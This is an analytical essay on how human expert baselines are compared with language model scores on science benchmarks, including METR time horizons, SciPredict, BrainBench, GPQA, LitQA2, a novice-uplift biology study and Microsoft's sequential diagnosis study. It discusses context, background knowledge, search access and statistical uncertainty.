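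Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, defend Lampinen's approach with the concept of an auxiliary task demand, a requirement of a test that can lower the score but is separate from the ability under study. In a test of grammar, working out what the experimenter wants is such a demand. The practice trials had reduced this demand for people, so in their view giving the model example sentences restored the balance. It is also hard to argue that the model got too much help, since the people had 40 trials with feedback and the model had at most eight sentences.

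The concept is harder to apply when it is unclear which skills belong to the ability being tested. Millière and Rathkopf discuss a dispute about analogies between strings of letters, where models did well with the ordinary alphabet and worse with a scrambled one. One side took this as evidence that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. The other replied that the scrambled version requires counting positions in the new alphabet, which language models do poorly without a tool, whereas people can look back at the alphabet on the page. Similar disputes can arise in tests of scientific reasoning. Formatting an answer is clearly separate from understanding an experiment, but converting units may be part of what the test is meant to measure. Evaluators should decide which skills count before they see the scores.

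Prompting can give a model an unfair advantage. If the experts saw no examples, giving the model five solved questions provides information they lacked. Testers can also try dozens of prompts and report the best result, which has no human equivalent unless the researchers refined the human instructions through pilot studies. In that case, Lampinen thinks some prompt tuning may be fair. He did not tune his own prompts, and he averaged results over three prompts for each condition. When he shuffled the sentences in these prompts into less balanced sets, model performance became noticeably worse but generally stayed at or above the human level.

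His comparison also lacks a score, because nobody has tested people on the nested sentences after just two written examples and no feedback. The gap at equal context is therefore still an estimate. The reanalysis of first encounters comes closest, but those people had already practised. A science benchmark can avoid this problem with little effort by giving the experts and the models the same page of instructions and solved examples from the start.

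### Familiarity with a project

A page of instructions can't replace the knowledge someone builds up by working on a project for months. METR, a research organisation that tests how well AI models carry out long tasks, measured how much this knowledge helped on a handful of jobs. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) rates the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it is predicted to have a 50% chance of completing. The timings come mainly from contractors who had about five years' relevant experience but had never seen the task before.

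To check how such timings relate to real work, the team took five recent issues from one of its own code repositories and later split one of them in two. They recorded how long the staff who maintain that code took to resolve each issue, then gave issues to outside contractors and to three models. Maintainers graded the results as they would a colleague's work, from 0 for a fundamentally wrong solution to 1 for one they could merge unchanged. The paper reports contractor times for four issues.

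| Issue | Maintainer | Contractor | Ratio | Extra time | Contractor's grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair a plotting step that could not find a file | 5 min | 81 min | 16 | 76 min | 1 |
| Reweight data in a statistical resampling step | 20 min | 113 min | about 5.5 | 93 min | 0.25 |
| One part of the divided issue (slightly altered) | 5 min | 69 min | 14 | 64 min | 1 |
| Add simple comments to ten files | 5 min | 93 min | 18.6 | 88 min | 0.75 |

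The finding that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers is based on four contractor attempts. The smallest ratio comes from work that still needed changes before the maintainers could accept it, so finishing it would have taken longer.

The ratio of contractor time to maintainer time varies more than the difference between them. In all four cases the contractor took about an hour to an hour and a half longer. That would fit a fixed amount of time spent getting oriented, which would greatly raise the ratio for a five-minute job but barely change it for a week-long one. METR's recordings of 50 other attempts are consistent with this, since on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, contractors spent between 25% and 75% of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Larger jobs presumably require more knowledge of the project, so the extra time would grow too, but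 we can't tell how fast from four short issues.

The difference matters when converting between contractor time and maintainer time. If a model has a time horizon of two hours in contractor time, dividing by 5 to 18 gives about 7 to 24 minutes of a maintainer's work, while subtracting a fixed 80 minutes gives 40 minutes.

The models' results fitted the contractor times better. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, all since superseded, never properly completed the commenting job in about 30 attempts, although a maintainer needed only five minutes. The strongest, o1, had a time horizon of about 39 minutes, so it should usually have completed a five-minute task and usually failed a 93-minute one. On the plotting repair, the models' average grades ranged from 0.35 to 0.875. Kwa and colleagues conclude that time horizons may correspond better to the labour of people with little context than to that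 of people with a lot.

Contractors often did not know the project's tools, and one had to ask what a particular program was. The models knew the tools but had trouble with the wider demands of a real codebase. Contractors and models can therefore score similarly on low-context work but have different needs, and a briefing document that helps one may do little for the other. Familiarity also affected grading. Different maintainers' grades for the same work correlated at 88% to 91%, compared with 50% to 60% for contractors.

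The comparison cannot completely isolate familiarity, because maintainers and contractors were different people. In a January 2026 note on the limits of the method, one of the paper's main authors at METR writes that top engineers, such as those at AI laboratories, would be faster than its contractors. Some of the gap may therefore reflect skill. A cleaner design would have the maintainers of two projects each work on both, so that the same people are tested with and without familiarity.

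In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page launched in February 2026 and updated since, METR explains that its human times probably overestimate how long an expert would need, because both the contractors and the models have much less context than a professional has at work. METR now specifies that a two-hour task is one that a new hire or freelancer could finish in two hours. Likewise, an eight-hour time horizon does not mean that a model can do eight hours of an experienced employee's normal work. METR deliberately makes its tasks self-contained to be fair to both humans and models, so the comparison is reasonably well matched, though with less context than most paid work involves.

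### From a code repository to a laboratory

All of this evidence comes from software, and unwritten knowledge could matter more or less in a laboratory. This includes which supplier's antibody works, which incubator runs warm, and why the group abandoned the published protocol two years ago. Like a software maintainer's knowledge, it is specific to the group, and people learn it by doing the work. It seems safe to expect that an outside biologist will do worse than a member of the group on that group's own problems, and that a model without access to the group will share some of the outsider's disadvantage.

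The 5-to-18 ratio should not carry over to laboratory work. Much laboratory time is spent waiting, and cells divide no faster for an experienced biologist than for a new one, which would shrink the ratio. Mistakes would increase it, because they can take longer to discover in a laboratory. A programmer who misunderstands a codebase often sees an error message within seconds, whereas a biologist who uses the wrong buffer may not find out for two weeks. Unfamiliarity would then lead to failed experiments more than extra minutes, and a timing study would miss much of its effect.

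The missing knowledge is also harder to recover in laboratory work. METR's contractors could read the code and, with enough time, reconstruct much of what the maintainers knew, but an outside biologist cannot reconstruct an incubator's history from a methods section. Some evaluators pay experts to review the literature before a test, but this supplies only published knowledge. A model faces the same limit, however much it has read, unless the laboratory keeps good records and shares them.

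How much local knowledge helps depends on the question. It should help little in identifying which gene the experimenters disabled when the benchmark supplies the full dataset. It should help more in predicting whether a particular group's crystallization will succeed, which may depend on details missing from the paper. Like the contractors, most of the scientists in published baselines lack this knowledge. The experts who searched for planted errors in OpenAI's protocol test, for example, were reading procedures from other people's laboratories. A model that outscores them has outscored competent newcomers, but finding out whether it would outscore the people who run those procedures every week requires baseliners from the laboratory where the work was done.

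## Background knowledge supplied with the question

Testers can't easily give an outsider a laboratory's unwritten knowledge, but they can supply published knowledge with the question. If a scientist and a model read the same summary of earlier findings, their background seems matched. In SciPredict, released in April 2026, Sehwag and colleagues tested human experts and 15 models with and without such summaries. The models predicted between 14% and 26% of the 405 experimental results correctly, and the experts about 20%. The summaries raised the models' scores by about 3 percentage points on average and the experts' score by less than 1.

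Those gains are weak evidence that models use background better than scientists do. Most of the models' gain came from facts they already knew, and the expert baseline is too small and too loosely described to show much about scientists in general.

### One question and five conditions

For each experiment, annotators trained in physics, chemistry or biology described the setup and measurements, and wrote a question about the outcome and a few background facts. About 40% of the questions are multiple-choice, 32% require a written answer and 28% require a number. Building the test took 7,380 expert hours, or roughly 18 hours per question.

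One question compares white-faced capuchins with another species of capuchin monkey. To measure social tolerance, researchers scattered pieces of apple in a small area and recorded what share of each group fed there together. They tested problem-solving with puzzle boxes that took one to three steps to open. The test-taker chooses among four outcomes: the two species are alike, or white-faced capuchins score higher on both measures, lower on both, or higher on tolerance and lower on problem-solving. The correct answer is that white-faced capuchins scored lower on both.

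The question comes with four background facts. Social tolerance helps animals of many species learn from each other. Both kinds of capuchin have a range of traditions. White-faced capuchins are less known for using tools, although they often handle objects. Brown capuchins and their close relatives use tools to get food and tolerate others nearby while they do it. Someone who had never read about monkeys could probably work out the right answer from these facts.

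Other background is much less useful. A chemistry question asks how three copper catalysts affect the breakdown of hydrogen peroxide at two temperatures. The background is that greener rocket propellants are in demand and can save money, and that chemists have broken down hydrogen peroxide over catalysts without precious metals. None of this helps rank the three catalysts. The average gain of 3 points therefore includes questions like this one as well as questions where the background nearly gives the answer.

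The models answered under five conditions, and the experts answered under two of them. The averages below come from the published scores and leave out the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B.

| Background supplied | Models' average | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.9% | 20.2% |
| All the annotators' facts | 23.0% | 21.0% |
| Only the annotators' facts that the model did not already know | 20.5% | Not tested |
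| Facts the model wrote for itself | 19.4% | Not tested |
| The annotators' facts and the model's own | 21.7% | Not tested |

All 15 models scored higher when given the annotators' facts, by 1.2 points for Llama 3.1 8B up to 5.8 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The number of models that outscored the experts rose from six to ten when these facts were supplied, so a claim about how many models beat scientists depends on which condition it refers to. The newest models tested, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, date from late 2025 and have since been superseded.

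### Identical text, different information

Two readers of the same text can gain very different amounts from it. One way to express the gain is to compare a reader's chance of choosing the right answer before and after reading:

information gained = log₂ [P(right answer | text and prior knowledge) / P(right answer | prior knowledge)]

The result is in bits, where one bit means the chance of being right has doubled. Suppose a specialist in capuchins has a 70% chance of answering the monkey question correctly without background and a 75% chance with it, while a physicist's chance rises from 25%, a pure guess, to 60%. The specialist gains 0.1 bits and the physicist 1.3 bits from the same four facts.

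Like the specialist, models already know most of the facts. Sehwag and colleagues turned every background fact into a question, about 1,350 in all, and tested each model on them. Llama 3.1 8B answered 72% correctly, and Claude Opus 4.5 answered 95%. They then supplied each model with only the facts it had got wrong. This raised the average score by 0.6 points, compared with 3.1 points for the full background. About four-fifths of the benefit therefore came from restating facts that the models could already produce, rather than from filling gaps in their knowledge.

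The split is approximate. Claude Opus 4.5 missed only 67 facts, so at least about 330 of its 405 questions came with no background in the shorter version. Its score in that version was still almost 3 points higher than without background. The published spread for this condition is zero for every model, which suggests a single run. Some of the increase is probably chance.

The quiz may also overstate how much usable knowledge the models had. Each question pointed directly at one fact, and the model could see the experiment's setup while answering. A model may report that brown capuchins use tools when asked about tool use, yet fail to use that fact when predicting who will open a puzzle box. Sehwag and colleagues suggest that restating a fact makes it more prominent and clarifies the terms of the question.

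The choice of facts may also be a clue. The annotators knew the result from reading the paper when they decided which background was relevant. A reader who sees a sentence about brown capuchins' tolerance learns both the fact and that someone who knew the outcome thought it worth mentioning. Scientists planning a real experiment don't have this clue, because nobody knows the result. The 3-point gain may therefore overstate how much a good literature review would improve a forecast. Evaluators could check this by having other experts compile the background before seeing the outcome.

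The same difference affects the comparison with background that the models wrote themselves. Of the 14 models in the table, 8 scored lower with their own facts than with none, and 6 scored higher. The changes ranged from a loss of 4.9 points for o3-mini to a gain of 3.5 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and averaged a loss of half a point. Twelve of the 14 scored lower with both their own facts and the annotators' facts than with the annotators' facts alone. Sehwag and colleagues conclude that models struggle to identify what background would help.

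The models had a harder task than the annotators, who knew both the question and its answer. Under the published prompt, the models had to list three to six key principles or facts given the field, the setup and the measurements, but not the question. A fairer test would show the model the question first and have some of the human experts write their own background as well. The existing result still suggests that a list of generally relevant facts can distract a model from better material.

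Nobody quizzed the experts on the background facts, so it is unknown how much of the text was new to them. Evaluators could give this quiz at the end of the session. A quiz beforehand would remind the experts of the facts and spoil the condition in which they answer without background.

### The experts' second answer

The experts answered 82 of the 405 questions correctly without background and 85 with it. The net gain was one question in each of the three sciences, and also one in each of the three formats (multiple-choice, written and numerical).

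A gain this small could easily be chance. The evidence for a real gain is strongest if exactly three answers changed and all of them became correct. Even then, if changes were equally likely to go either way, all three would go in the same direction a quarter of the time. If, for example, 15 answers became correct and 12 became wrong, the 95% confidence interval for the experts' gain would run from about −1.8 to 3.3 points. That range includes the models' average gain, so the experts may have benefited from background as much as the models did.

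Every expert answered first without the background and then with it, so the order effects described earlier could have raised or lowered the second score. Evaluators could test models under the same conditions by showing each model its first answer and reasoning, adding the background, and asking it to keep or revise its answer.

One expert's full response, published as a sample, suggests that an expert can keep the same answer after reading the background. The question asks for a ratio that describes how the number of protons varies between collisions of gold nuclei. The expert first answered 0.4, the top of the accepted range of 0.25 to 0.40, then gave the same answer after reading the background, with almost exactly the same explanation. The background contained very little new information for this expert, because the first explanation already included two of the three background facts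 (how the ratio relates to standard measures of spread, and that it would equal one if the particles were uncorrelated).

Experts were more confident when they had the background. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated their confidence 4 or 5 for 167 of their first answers and 188 of their second answers. In each round, about 29% of these confident answers were correct.

Experts also rated how predictable each result was without running the experiment. Their accuracy rose from 3% on the questions they rated least predictable to 76% on those they rated most predictable, but only from 12% to 30% between the lowest and highest levels of confidence. Sehwag and colleagues treat this as evidence that scientists recognise which predictions to trust and models do not.

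It is odd that people would judge a question's predictability so much better than they judge their own answer to it. The experts' two rounds share one predictability rating per question, which the sample response lists after both answers, while models gave a rating in every reply. The paper does not specify whether the experts gave their rating before or after learning the correct result. If they gave it after, it would partly reflect hindsight. The apparent advantage over models therefore needs a check in which experts and models both give their ratings before they see the correct answer.

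### Who the experts were

Sehwag and colleagues do not state how many people took part, but they report that 74.4% had doctorates and 17.9% had master's degrees, and that 48.7% specialised in biology, 33.3% in chemistry and 17.9% in physics. The smallest group that fits these percentages is 39 people (19 biologists, 13 chemists and 7 physicists), though multiples of 39 would also fit. If there were 39 people, each answered about ten questions on average.

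The confidence ratings in each round add up to 405, so each question got one expert's answer per round. This makes it impossible to measure how often two experts would have agreed, or to tell a hard question from one given to the wrong expert. Each question took about 18 expert hours to build, so collecting a second and third answer would probably have added relatively little work.

Some questions may have gone to the wrong experts. The paper describes matching each expert to questions in their area of active research, but the table of experts' fields lists zoology under quantum and atomic physics and also under optics and particle physics. It lists digital technologies applied to education under catalysis and polymer chemistry. These labels may describe a person's degree and omit later experience, and the table doesn't show how many questions each person answered. One zoologist answering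 one physics question would hardly affect the total, but each question had only one answer, so no other expert's answer could correct for a bad match.

The choice of experts matters most in chemistry, where they answered 8.8% of the questions correctly, compared with 23.2% in biology and 26.0% in physics. Without background knowledge, all 15 models beat the experts in chemistry, but only Claude Opus 4.5 beat them in physics, by a third of a percentage point. Gemini 3 Pro, the best model without background knowledge, answered about 20 more questions correctly than the experts, and about 18 of those were in chemistry. The models averaged 18% in chemistry, only slightly below their overall average. Chemistry may be unusually hard for people to predict, or a few of the roughly 13 chemists may have been weak or badly matched to their questions. Testing a second group of chemists could show which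 explanation is right.

Sehwag and colleagues also do not say whether the experts could search the web. They turned off search for the models because a model might otherwise find the original paper and copy the result. The expert in the sample response cites papers from 1999 and 2021, and the second version adds figure numbers, which few people would know from memory, so that expert probably had the papers open. Any such access would make the comparison less equal, since search can change scores considerably.

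Even with perfect matching and clear rules, 405 answers give only a rough estimate. A score of 20% has a standard error of 2.0 percentage points, so its 95% confidence interval is about 4 points either way. Without background knowledge, 12 of the 15 models scored inside the corresponding interval around the experts' exact score. If 39 people each answered about ten questions and each person's answers had a correlation of 0.05 with one another, the interval would widen to nearly 5 points either way.

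Without background, Gemini 3 Pro leads by 5.0 points, with an interval of roughly −0.7 to 10.8 if we ignore this clustering and the fact that people and models answered the same questions. With background, the best models lead by 6.3 points, with an interval of 0.5 to 12.2, which just excludes zero. But picking the best of 15 models exaggerates the lead, because the top scorer is likely to have had some luck. The data are consistent with these models and experts being roughly level overall, but they do not support ranking individual models against scientists.

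### BrainBench and the abstract as context

An earlier test found a much larger lead for models. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) introduced BrainBench, which has 200 pairs of abstracts. One abstract in each pair came from a 2023 issue of the *Journal of Neuroscience*. The other was a copy in which neuroscientists had changed the result, for example by replacing "decreases" with "increases", without changing the background or methods. The 15 models picked the real abstract 81.4% of the time on average, compared with 63.4% for 171 neuroscientists and 50% for guessing. Counting only the answers from people in the top fifth of self-rated expertise on each item raised the human score to 66.2%.

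The neuroscientists saw both versions and chose one. The models never stated a choice. Luo and colleagues gave them each abstract separately and calculated how surprising its words were, using a measure called perplexity:

perplexity = exp[−(1/t) × Σ log P(word | preceding words)]

Here t is the number of tokens, the words or word fragments that models process. The abstract with the lower perplexity counted as the model's answer, however small the difference. Suppose two 200-word abstracts differ in one word, and the model gives that word a probability of 30% in the real version and 10% in the altered one. If all the other words were equally likely in both and the real abstract had a perplexity of 10, the altered one would have a perplexity of about 10.06, and the model's answer would be correct.

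This scoring keeps misunderstood instructions and badly formatted replies from affecting a model's results. It has no counterpart for people, who must read, compare and decide. It also measures something different from what a scientist gets by asking a chatbot, and in this test, models tuned for conversation did worse than their untuned versions. A model's text probabilities can contain useful information about a result that its answers express poorly.

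A model could also score well on perplexity by detecting clumsy editing, since the original authors wrote one abstract and other people altered it to make the second. Luo and colleagues have some evidence that this isn't the whole explanation. When they gave models only the sentences that contained the changed results, accuracy fell sharply. It also fell when they mixed in sentences from other abstracts in the same subfield. The models were therefore using the particular study's background and methods, beyond any benefit from seeing neuroscience text in general.

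Luo and colleagues attribute the models' lead over people to this ability to combine information across the abstract. The experiment shows that the models needed the surrounding text, but nobody tested the neuroscientists without it, and their accuracy might have fallen just as much.

### What prior exposure can explain

A model's training data might also have included the real abstract. Luo and colleagues checked for memorisation by comparing a text's perplexity, which measures how poorly the model predicts it, with how well an ordinary compression program could shrink it. A passage that is hard to compress but easy for the model to predict has probably been memorised. The Gettysburg Address showed this pattern, but the BrainBench abstracts did not. Models also did no better on abstracts from early 2023 than on later ones, although the early ones had more time to enter the training data.

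The compression check is better at finding text that appears many times in a model's training data than text that appears once. For some models, Luo and colleagues knew which scientific articles were in the training data, and those articles scored much the same as articles that were not. Even if the check finds no sign of a text, the text may therefore have appeared once in the training data. Training a model on a known set of documents is a more reliable safeguard.

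Luo, Sun and Love (2024), in *Matching domain experts by training from scratch on domain knowledge*, trained a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a small model design from 2019, only on neuroscience publications from 2002 to 2022. It scored 63% on BrainBench, almost the same as the neuroscientists. This score depended on a vocabulary of word fragments built from neuroscience text, which kept more technical terms whole. The same design scored lower when trained with the standard vocabulary. A version trained first on web pages and then on neuroscience reached 63.5%, while one trained only on web pages scored below the experts.

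With only 200 questions, the margin of error on the small model's score is nearly 7 points either way, so the close match with people is partly luck. The result is still informative because this model had no access to the 2023 abstracts and had far less general knowledge than the large ones. Exposure to the patterns of one literature was apparently enough to reach expert-level accuracy. Luo and colleagues suggest that such patterns may also explain the larger models' success more than general reasoning does. This is unproven, since the larger models scored about 18 points higher and could have gained those points another way.

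The small model was trained on 1.3 billion word fragments, or about a billion words, which would take a person some 22 years to read at 250 words a minute for eight hours a day. People and models read the same abstracts in BrainBench, but the model had been trained on more of the literature than any neuroscientist could read. People and models also found different questions hard. The rank correlation between question difficulty for people and for models averaged only 0.15, compared with 0.75 between one model and another. Equal scores on this test therefore do not mean that people and models reached their answers in the same way.

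SciPredict later added questions that require a number or a written prediction, and 60% of cases have no options to choose from. When Sehwag and colleagues removed the options from the multiple-choice questions, nearly all the models did worse, which suggests that the options supply useful context. The researchers did not give the experts this version. SciPredict also covers three sciences and, unlike BrainBench, has an expert baseline condition with added background.

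Models' confidence tracked their accuracy in BrainBench but barely did so in SciPredict. BrainBench measured confidence by the difference in perplexity between the abstracts, and models were more accurate when the difference was large. SciPredict had models rate their own confidence in words, and they usually rated it highly. The results may differ because of the questions or because of how confidence was measured. Five of the SciPredict models, from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families, have public weights, so researchers could test this by applying the BrainBench method to their multiple-choice answers.

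## Search, tools and time

Human experts and language models at least read the same text when a tester supplies background with the question. If they look things up themselves, the information they find depends on how well and how long they search, and on what their tools can reach.

GPQA ("Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A"), which David Rein and colleagues released in November 2023, was an early attempt to write science questions that people could not answer by searching the web. Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote its 448 questions, each with four options. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that skilled non-experts with unrestricted web access answered 34% correctly, spending more than 30 minutes per question on average, while people who held or were pursuing a PhD in the question's field scored 65%. It also reports that GPT-4 scored 39%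 on GPQA Diamond, a harder subset of 198 questions.

Guessing alone gets 25%. If people either know an answer or guess at random, the share they know is:

share known = (score − 25%) / 75%

That gives 12% for the non-experts and 53% for the experts, so half an hour on the web was a poor substitute for training. Measuring how much the web helped would require a group of non-experts working without it.

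### Four expert scores for one test

People who compare models with experts on GPQA quote at least four different human scores.

| Expert score | Who answered | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | Experts who checked the questions for GPQA's authors | All 448 |
| 74% | The same experts, discounting clear mistakes they recognised afterwards | All 448 |
| 81.3% | The same experts | Diamond |
| Just under 70% | Other experts with PhDs, whom OpenAI recruited in 2024 | Diamond |

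LabIndex, a catalogue of benchmarks, lists the 65%, 74% and 81.3% figures together. The remaining figure comes from a press report quoted in Human Progress' *In awe scientists impressed by latest ChatGPT model o1*. The figures are often mixed up. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* pairs the 65% with the Diamond questions, although it belongs to the full set. In *FrontierScience*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) credit an expert baseline of 70% to the original GPQA paper, but it is probably the score of OpenAI's recruits.

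The 81.3% is a poor baseline because GPQA used those same experts' answers to choose the Diamond questions. It kept questions that both experts got right and most non-experts got wrong. The experts would have scored 100% if that rule had been applied strictly, so GPQA presumably made exceptions for some mistakes that an expert later acknowledged. Either way, the selection raised the experts' score and lowered the non-experts'.

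OpenAI's recruits had no part in the selection, so their score is the best one to compare with a model's Diamond score, but it is poorly documented. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) says only that the company recruited experts with PhDs. It doesn't say how many there were, how long they had or whether they could search.

OpenAI's o1 outscored those experts in September 2024 with 77.3%, and Wang and colleagues report 92% for GPT-5.2, released in late 2025. Vals AI's results page *GPQA Diamond*, updated on September 1, 2026, lists Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 95.45% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 95.20%. The company no longer runs the test on new models. Artificial Analysis lists GPT-6 Astra at 96.3% and Gemini 3.8 Flash at 95.3%, a difference of two questions. The research group Epoch AI calls GPQA "clearly saturated" in *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026).

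Scores this high may exceed what a model could get from knowledge and guessing alone. LabIndex cites an Epoch AI estimate that about 8% of the questions may be invalid. A model that knew every valid answer and guessed on the rest would average about 94%. Either fewer questions are invalid than estimated, or some models repeat errors in the answer key, which they could have learned in training.

The old human scores still measure something narrower than general reasoning. From the New World's *GPQA is not a reasoning benchmark* objects that the test requires highly specific expertise by design, since its creators wanted questions that generalists could not solve. The 65% to 70% is roughly how often specialists' answers match an answer key written by another specialist in their field. The 34% is how often capable outsiders answered correctly with the web of 2023. Repeating the outsiders' test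 today would take precautions, because search engines now put AI-written answers above the results.

### A library that contains the answers

Models normally take GPQA closed-book. On questions about the scientific literature, giving them a search tool can reverse the result. LitQA2, part of the biology benchmark LAB-Bench, asks for details that usually appear in a single paper. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a safety assessment of a coding model with 32 billion parameters, tested that model and three other open models on 199 of these questions, with and without help.

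In the closed-book version of LitQA2, the models received only the question and its options. In the other version, they could also make up to five calls to PaperQA2, a program that retrieves relevant passages from papers, before receiving the question again and giving a final answer. Meta wrote that access to the tool "dramatically" raised scores. LitQA2 with the tool was the only LAB-Bench condition in the report where models did not fall below the human expert baseline.

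Meta had loaded PaperQA2 with all the papers that the questions came from. A model still had to write a good query and interpret the results, but it was searching perhaps a couple of hundred papers, while a biologist with a browser has to find the same paper among millions. Laurent and colleagues found that models did worse when they had to locate the paper themselves, so the small library probably accounts for a good part of the gain. A test could give the experts the same library to compare how well each side reads papers, or give the models the open literature to compare the whole task, including the search.

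A tool helps only if it fits the task and the model uses it well. On LAB-Bench's questions about DNA sequences, Meta let the models run Python with four molecular biology libraries, again with up to five calls, but they still scored below the experts. Meta also warns that good tools may hide differences between models. If the tool finds the right passage, a weak model can copy the answer from it as easily as a strong one. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that scaffolds have a huge effect on tests of agents, especially for weaker models.

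### Novices, experts and models on the same tests

Language models are themselves tools. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) measured how much they help people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. The study used eight sets of tasks and compared the novices with experts and with models working alone. The table covers the Virology Capabilities Test and a companion test of practical laboratory knowledge.

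| Group | Resources | Time per question | Virology test | Companion test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided novices | Web search and other sources, no language models | Up to 90 minutes | 5.1% | 10.4% |
| Aided novices | The same, plus several language models | Up to 90 minutes | 27.7% | 41.3% |
| Experts | Anything except language models and colleagues | 15 to 30 minutes | 22.2% | 31.0% |
| Models alone | One prompt without examples | Unreported | About 44% (o3) | 41.1% (average) |

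The 44% estimate combines two other sources. Justen (2025) found in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* that o3, one of the models the novices could use, scored twice as high as expert virologists on the text-only questions. Meta puts the experts at 22% on those questions and the four open models it tested at between 23.8% and 40.7%. Meta's table gives the expert score a margin of error of zero, although that score is an estimate from a limited number of people.

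Each question on both tests lists several statements, and the test-taker must select every true one and no false ones. The format given to experts and models had 4 to 10 statements per question. Random guessing would get a four-statement question right once in 16 tries and a ten-statement question right once in 1,024. The unaided novices' score of 5.1% on the virology test is therefore close to chance, even though they had three to six times as long per question as the experts.

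All novices recorded their best answer every 30 minutes. The unaided novices' scores barely changed between checkpoints across the study, while aided novices improved over time on most of the tests. Extra time helps people more when they can use it, so two groups given equal time do not necessarily benefit equally.

The effect of model access is large enough to trust, at least for these participants. Ten people, mostly from non-scientific backgrounds, answered the virology questions, switching between the aided and unaided conditions from one task to the next. With 60 questions and one answer per question in each condition, the 22.6-point difference is about three and a half standard errors, though ten people are few to generalise from. Across all eight sets, Zhang and colleagues report that aided novices were 4.16 times more accurate, but this is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5%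 to just over 17%, or about three and a half times.

The aided novices' lead over the experts is much less certain. It was 5.5 points on the virology test, where the novices' score alone has a standard error of nearly 6 points. The experts also had less time and no language models. On a third test, covering molecular biology, the experts scored higher, with 32.5% to the novices' 25.3%. The study did not test experts with language models, which would be the natural comparison for a laboratory that already uses them.

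On most tests, the best model working alone beat novices who used models. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the novices did not know how to use the models well or when to trust them. About 83% of participants who used models tried to verify the models' answers, which is sensible but can lead a novice to reject a correct answer.

The clearest exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, where aided novices scored 27.8% and the best model 21.1%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the novices' lead to the back-and-forth between person and model. Search is another possible explanation. A few participants found the exact questions online, which is why the researchers stopped collecting data on that test early. There were also only 18 questions, so the lead amounts to little more than one question.

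On the longest task, which allowed up to 13 hours, the mismatch instead favored the human participants. The researchers gave them the key paper, while the models working alone had to find the relevant literature. Novices scored 58.2% without language models and 53.4% with them, a difference that was not statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues think providing the paper removed the part of the work where a model would have helped most. The comparison with models working alone has further problems because the researchers accidentally left a required section out of the human instructions and scored a model's refusal to answer as zero.

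To keep the unaided group from using AI, the researchers required participants to search with Google's "Web" tab, which avoids AI summaries, and logged every request to a model on the study's platform. They could not rule out AI use elsewhere, but most of these participants worked in person for hourly pay with no bonus for correct answers. This gave them little reason to cheat, and perhaps also less reason to persist with a hard question.

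### Doctors without search

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study that allowed no search, found a much wider gap. It turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into step-by-step exercises. The physician or model starts with two or three sentences about a patient, then asks questions and orders tests. A separate language model holds the case file and reveals only what the test-taker requests.

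Twenty-one physicians from the US and UK, with a median of 12 years' experience, diagnosed 19.9% of their cases correctly. The best of them reached 41%. OpenAI's o3 scored 78.6%, and Microsoft's strongest system, which has o3 play a panel of doctors with different roles, scored 85.5%.

Microsoft told the physicians not to use outside resources, including search engines, language models and online medical references. Nori and colleagues give three reasons. The original cases are online, so a search could turn up the diagnosis. Some search engines show AI-generated summaries that might contain hints. The researchers also wanted to measure the physicians' own diagnostic ability rather than that of AI tools.

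Nori and colleagues acknowledge that physicians don't normally work like this, but search, read guidelines, and consult textbooks and colleagues. All 21 physicians were generalists, who might refer many of these patients to a specialist. The researchers call their physician score a "first-order approximation" but argue that the results are still relevant to clinicians in remote or poorly equipped places.

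The risk of finding the published case justifies barring open web search, but not every other resource. A textbook printed before the case appeared cannot reveal its diagnosis, so Microsoft could have supplied a set of offline references and still prevented leaks.

The standard prompt gave the models no search tool either, but the ban on references probably hurt the physicians more, because they normally look up much of the detail that a model retains from training. In the study by McDuff and colleagues, search and references raised doctors' scores by 10.8 points. Adding that to the physicians' 19.9% gives about 31%, well below o3's score. This estimate is rough, because McDuff's doctors saw each case in full and could list ten possible diagnoses. Still, the ban seems unlikely to explain most of the gap. Access to specialists might have helped more, but the study did not measure it.

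Spending on tests doesn't explain the gap either. The physicians ordered tests and visits worth $2,963 per case, while o3 spent $7,850 and so had more information. But GPT-4o scored 49.3% while spending $2,745, and a cheaper version of Microsoft's panel scored 79.9% at about $2,400. In the main comparison, physicians worked on the newest 56 cases and models on all 304. Models tended to do better on those 56, so this mismatch makes the gap look smaller. Most of the 56 cases also appeared after the models' training data ended, so memorisation is an unlikely explanation.

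Testers have to bar or restrict search whenever the answer is already online, as Sehwag and colleagues did for the models in SciPredict. GPQA could allow the open web because its questions were new, but that works only until the questions are published. Wang and colleagues commissioned original problems for FrontierScience and kept several hundred of them private, partly to detect whether the published ones leak into training data.

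Barring search also removes part of an expert's skill. An experienced scientist knows which database to check, which papers to distrust and when a question is settled enough to stop reading. A closed-book baseline doesn't measure these skills, so it understates how well the same person would perform at work.

### Hours, tokens and attempts

Instructions and pay influence how long people work, even without a formal time limit. The physicians in Microsoft's study had no limit but were asked to complete as many cases as possible. They averaged 36 cases each and spent only 11.8 minutes per case. GPQA's non-experts spent well over twice as long on a multiple-choice question.

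A model's effort is usually measured in tokens. Meta allowed up to 65,536 tokens per response, or about 49,000 words, which would take a person more than three hours to read at 250 words a minute. A model can write that much in far less time, and there is no sound way to convert its tokens into minutes of human thought.

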